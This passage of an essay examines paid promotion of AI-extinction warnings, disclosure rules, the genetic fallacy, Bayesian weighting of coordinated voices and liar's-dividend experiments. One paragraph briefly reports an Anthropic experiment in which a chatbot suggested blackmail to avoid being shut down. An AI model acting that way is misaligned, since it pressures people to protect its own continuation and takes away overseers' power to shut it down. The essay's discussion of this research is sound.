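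Without such records, people guess from patterns. In April 2026, minutes after a gunman breached the White House Correspondents' Dinner, dozens of pro-Trump influencers posted that the attack showed why Trump needed his planned ballroom. Ashley St. Clair, a former pro-Trump influencer, said that such influencers are paid and coordinate in group chats, but she produced no documents. Trump had made the same point moments before, so many of the influencers could have copied him. A rule requiring influencers to disclose payments would help settle such cases and would protect unpaid influencers from false accusations.

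A 2020 meta-analysis of experiments on sponsored content, by Martin Eisend and colleagues, found that disclosing a sponsor made people more likely to recognise an attempt to persuade them. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and of the message's credibility. Most of this research is about products, and people may be more forgiving of a charity that pays to spread a warning than of a company that pays to promote its product.

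Disclosure puts honest sponsors at a disadvantage. Viewers discount a video that carries ControlAI's name, but they trust a message from a hidden sponsor as they would one from an ordinary user. Elmas cites a recent experiment in which labeling content as AI-generated made it seem less authentic and made nearby unlabeled content seem more authentic. Sponsorship labels could have the same effect, so a rule that only honest groups obey might leave the public easier to deceive.

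### Does promotion make a claim less likely to be true?

A promoted claim can still be true, but people often conclude that a claim is false because someone promoted it. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. In the Indonesian vaccine experiment, celebrities posted messages that researchers had chosen for them, and vaccines do prevent disease. Promotion can't show that a claim about AI is false either, because some groups pay to spread the message that AI could kill everyone and others pay to attack it, and the two sides can't both be wrong about whether it could.

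A warning's origin matters when readers have only the speaker's word for it. If a researcher writes that his colleagues are terrified, and it turns out that a rival company paid him to write it, readers should set his report aside. Origin matters much less when others can check the claim. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI dangers, told an audience at the Berkeley event about a video that had flopped, which covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Viewers have good reason to suspect that he chose the title for effect, but his motives don't change the results in the paper, and reading it is a better response than dismissing the experiment.

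Origin also matters when the number of voices is part of the evidence. Suppose a reader puts the risk of extinction at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and ten researchers then say that they are worried. Suppose each worried researcher is 1.5 times as likely to say so if the danger is real. If the ten formed their views independently, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times:

1:9 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58:9, or about 87%

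If all ten were repeating what one of them had told the others, they count as one voice:

1:9 × 1.5 = 1.5:9, or about 14%

So a reader who discovers that the ten were coordinating should lower the estimate a great deal, from 87% to 14%. If the one original voice turns out to be worthless too, the estimate goes back to 10%. Nothing in the discovery justifies going below 10%, because losing a reason to believe something is not a reason to disbelieve it. (The numbers are invented.)

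Promotion could count against a claim if people secretly promoted false claims more often than true ones. If they did so twice as often, an estimate of 10% (odds of 1:9) would fall to about 5% (1:18). This may be a reasonable assumption about miracle cures, since a cure that works can rely on doctors to recommend it. It is less plausible for AI extinction, because the people who fund warnings believe the danger is real and can't test it any better than their critics can. They would presumably pay for much the same videos whether or not they were right.

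A speaker whose warning is promoted may still be sincere. *Digital astroturfing in politics* (Kovic, Rauchfleisch and colleagues, 2018) notes that even astroturfing can involve unpaid sympathisers who sincerely support the cause. Professionals can also gain influence over a genuine movement after it has started. The paper's example is the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that seems to have combined real local activism with organisers' efforts to steer it.

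*Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the question of whether the public behind a message is authentic from the question of whether the organisation behind it is sincere. Some examples from the AI debate fit neither "genuine" nor "fake" very well. Hank Green, the host whose science channel ControlAI paid, says he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers are real and he has been open about his own opinion, but the money came from people who are much more worried than he is. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, "John Doomer" expressed far more alarm than Green, but on behalf of people who felt none.

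### When people call a real warning fake

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a sincere warning because someone has falsely called it staged. The closest research is on the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gets from claiming that a true and damaging story is fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested for this benefit in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed opponents.

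When participants had read about the remark, both replies raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed the politician when he stayed silent, but only 32–34% did when he called the story fake. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable. A plain denial may have worked nearly as well, since Schiff and colleagues couldn't detect a clear difference between denying the remark and calling the story fake.

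The politician's replies mostly failed when participants had seen the remark on video. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate what the politician gained from replying.

It is less clear that the false claims changed what people believed. In the final experiment, which asked about this most directly, 44% of participants believed the politician had made the remark when he stayed silent, compared with 35–36% when he claimed it was misinformation. The earlier experiments found no clear difference in belief between such claims and silence, even though support rose. Perhaps some participants were glad of an excuse to keep supporting the politician, or admired him for fighting back. Similarly, a voter might repeat that a warning about AI is a hoax without having become less worried.

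The politicians in Schiff and colleagues' study were defending themselves, while people who falsely call a warning staged are usually attacking someone else. These accusers may be more convincing because they seem to have less at stake, or less convincing because they have no particular knowledge of what happened. Video would probably also do less to rebut them. A recording can prove that a politician made a remark, but nobody denied that Coxon wrote his post, and seeing him on television doesn't reveal who helped him get there.

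Accusations are also easy to make and hard to disprove, because nobody can prove that no secret arrangement exists. Suppose 90 of 100 warnings are sincere and 10 are engineered, and critics accuse all 10 engineered warnings and half of the sincere ones. A reader who ignores every accused warning avoids the 10 engineered ones but also misses 45 sincere ones. More careful critics would improve this ratio, but a critic who only wants people to ignore the warnings has no reason to be careful.

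Teaching people to be suspicious could make this worse. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, trying to spot bots left people less confident in their own judgement and more inclined to think that bots were widespread. The share who favoured the strictest rules on bots also rose, from 27% to 39%. Schiff and colleagues found little sign that a single false claim of misinformation reduces trust in the media, but they didn't test the effect of hearing such claims every day.

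None of these experiments used a warning about AI. The focus groups did hear AI executives' warnings, but nobody told the participants that a warning was staged. A direct test would show everyone the same warning from a researcher and randomly vary what they learn about it. One group would learn nothing more, and each of the others would learn either that he asked ten friends to share it, that a firm booked his interviews, that a competitor paid him, or that someone accused him of being paid and a fact-checker found this to be false. Participants would then answer separate questions about whether he meant it and how likely extinction is.

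The researchers would also need a group that never saw the warning. If people who learn that a competitor paid for it end up with the same estimate of the risk as this group, they have discounted the message. If their estimate is lower, they are treating the promotion as evidence that AI is safe. The difference could be small, and the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting one of 0.1 standard deviations.
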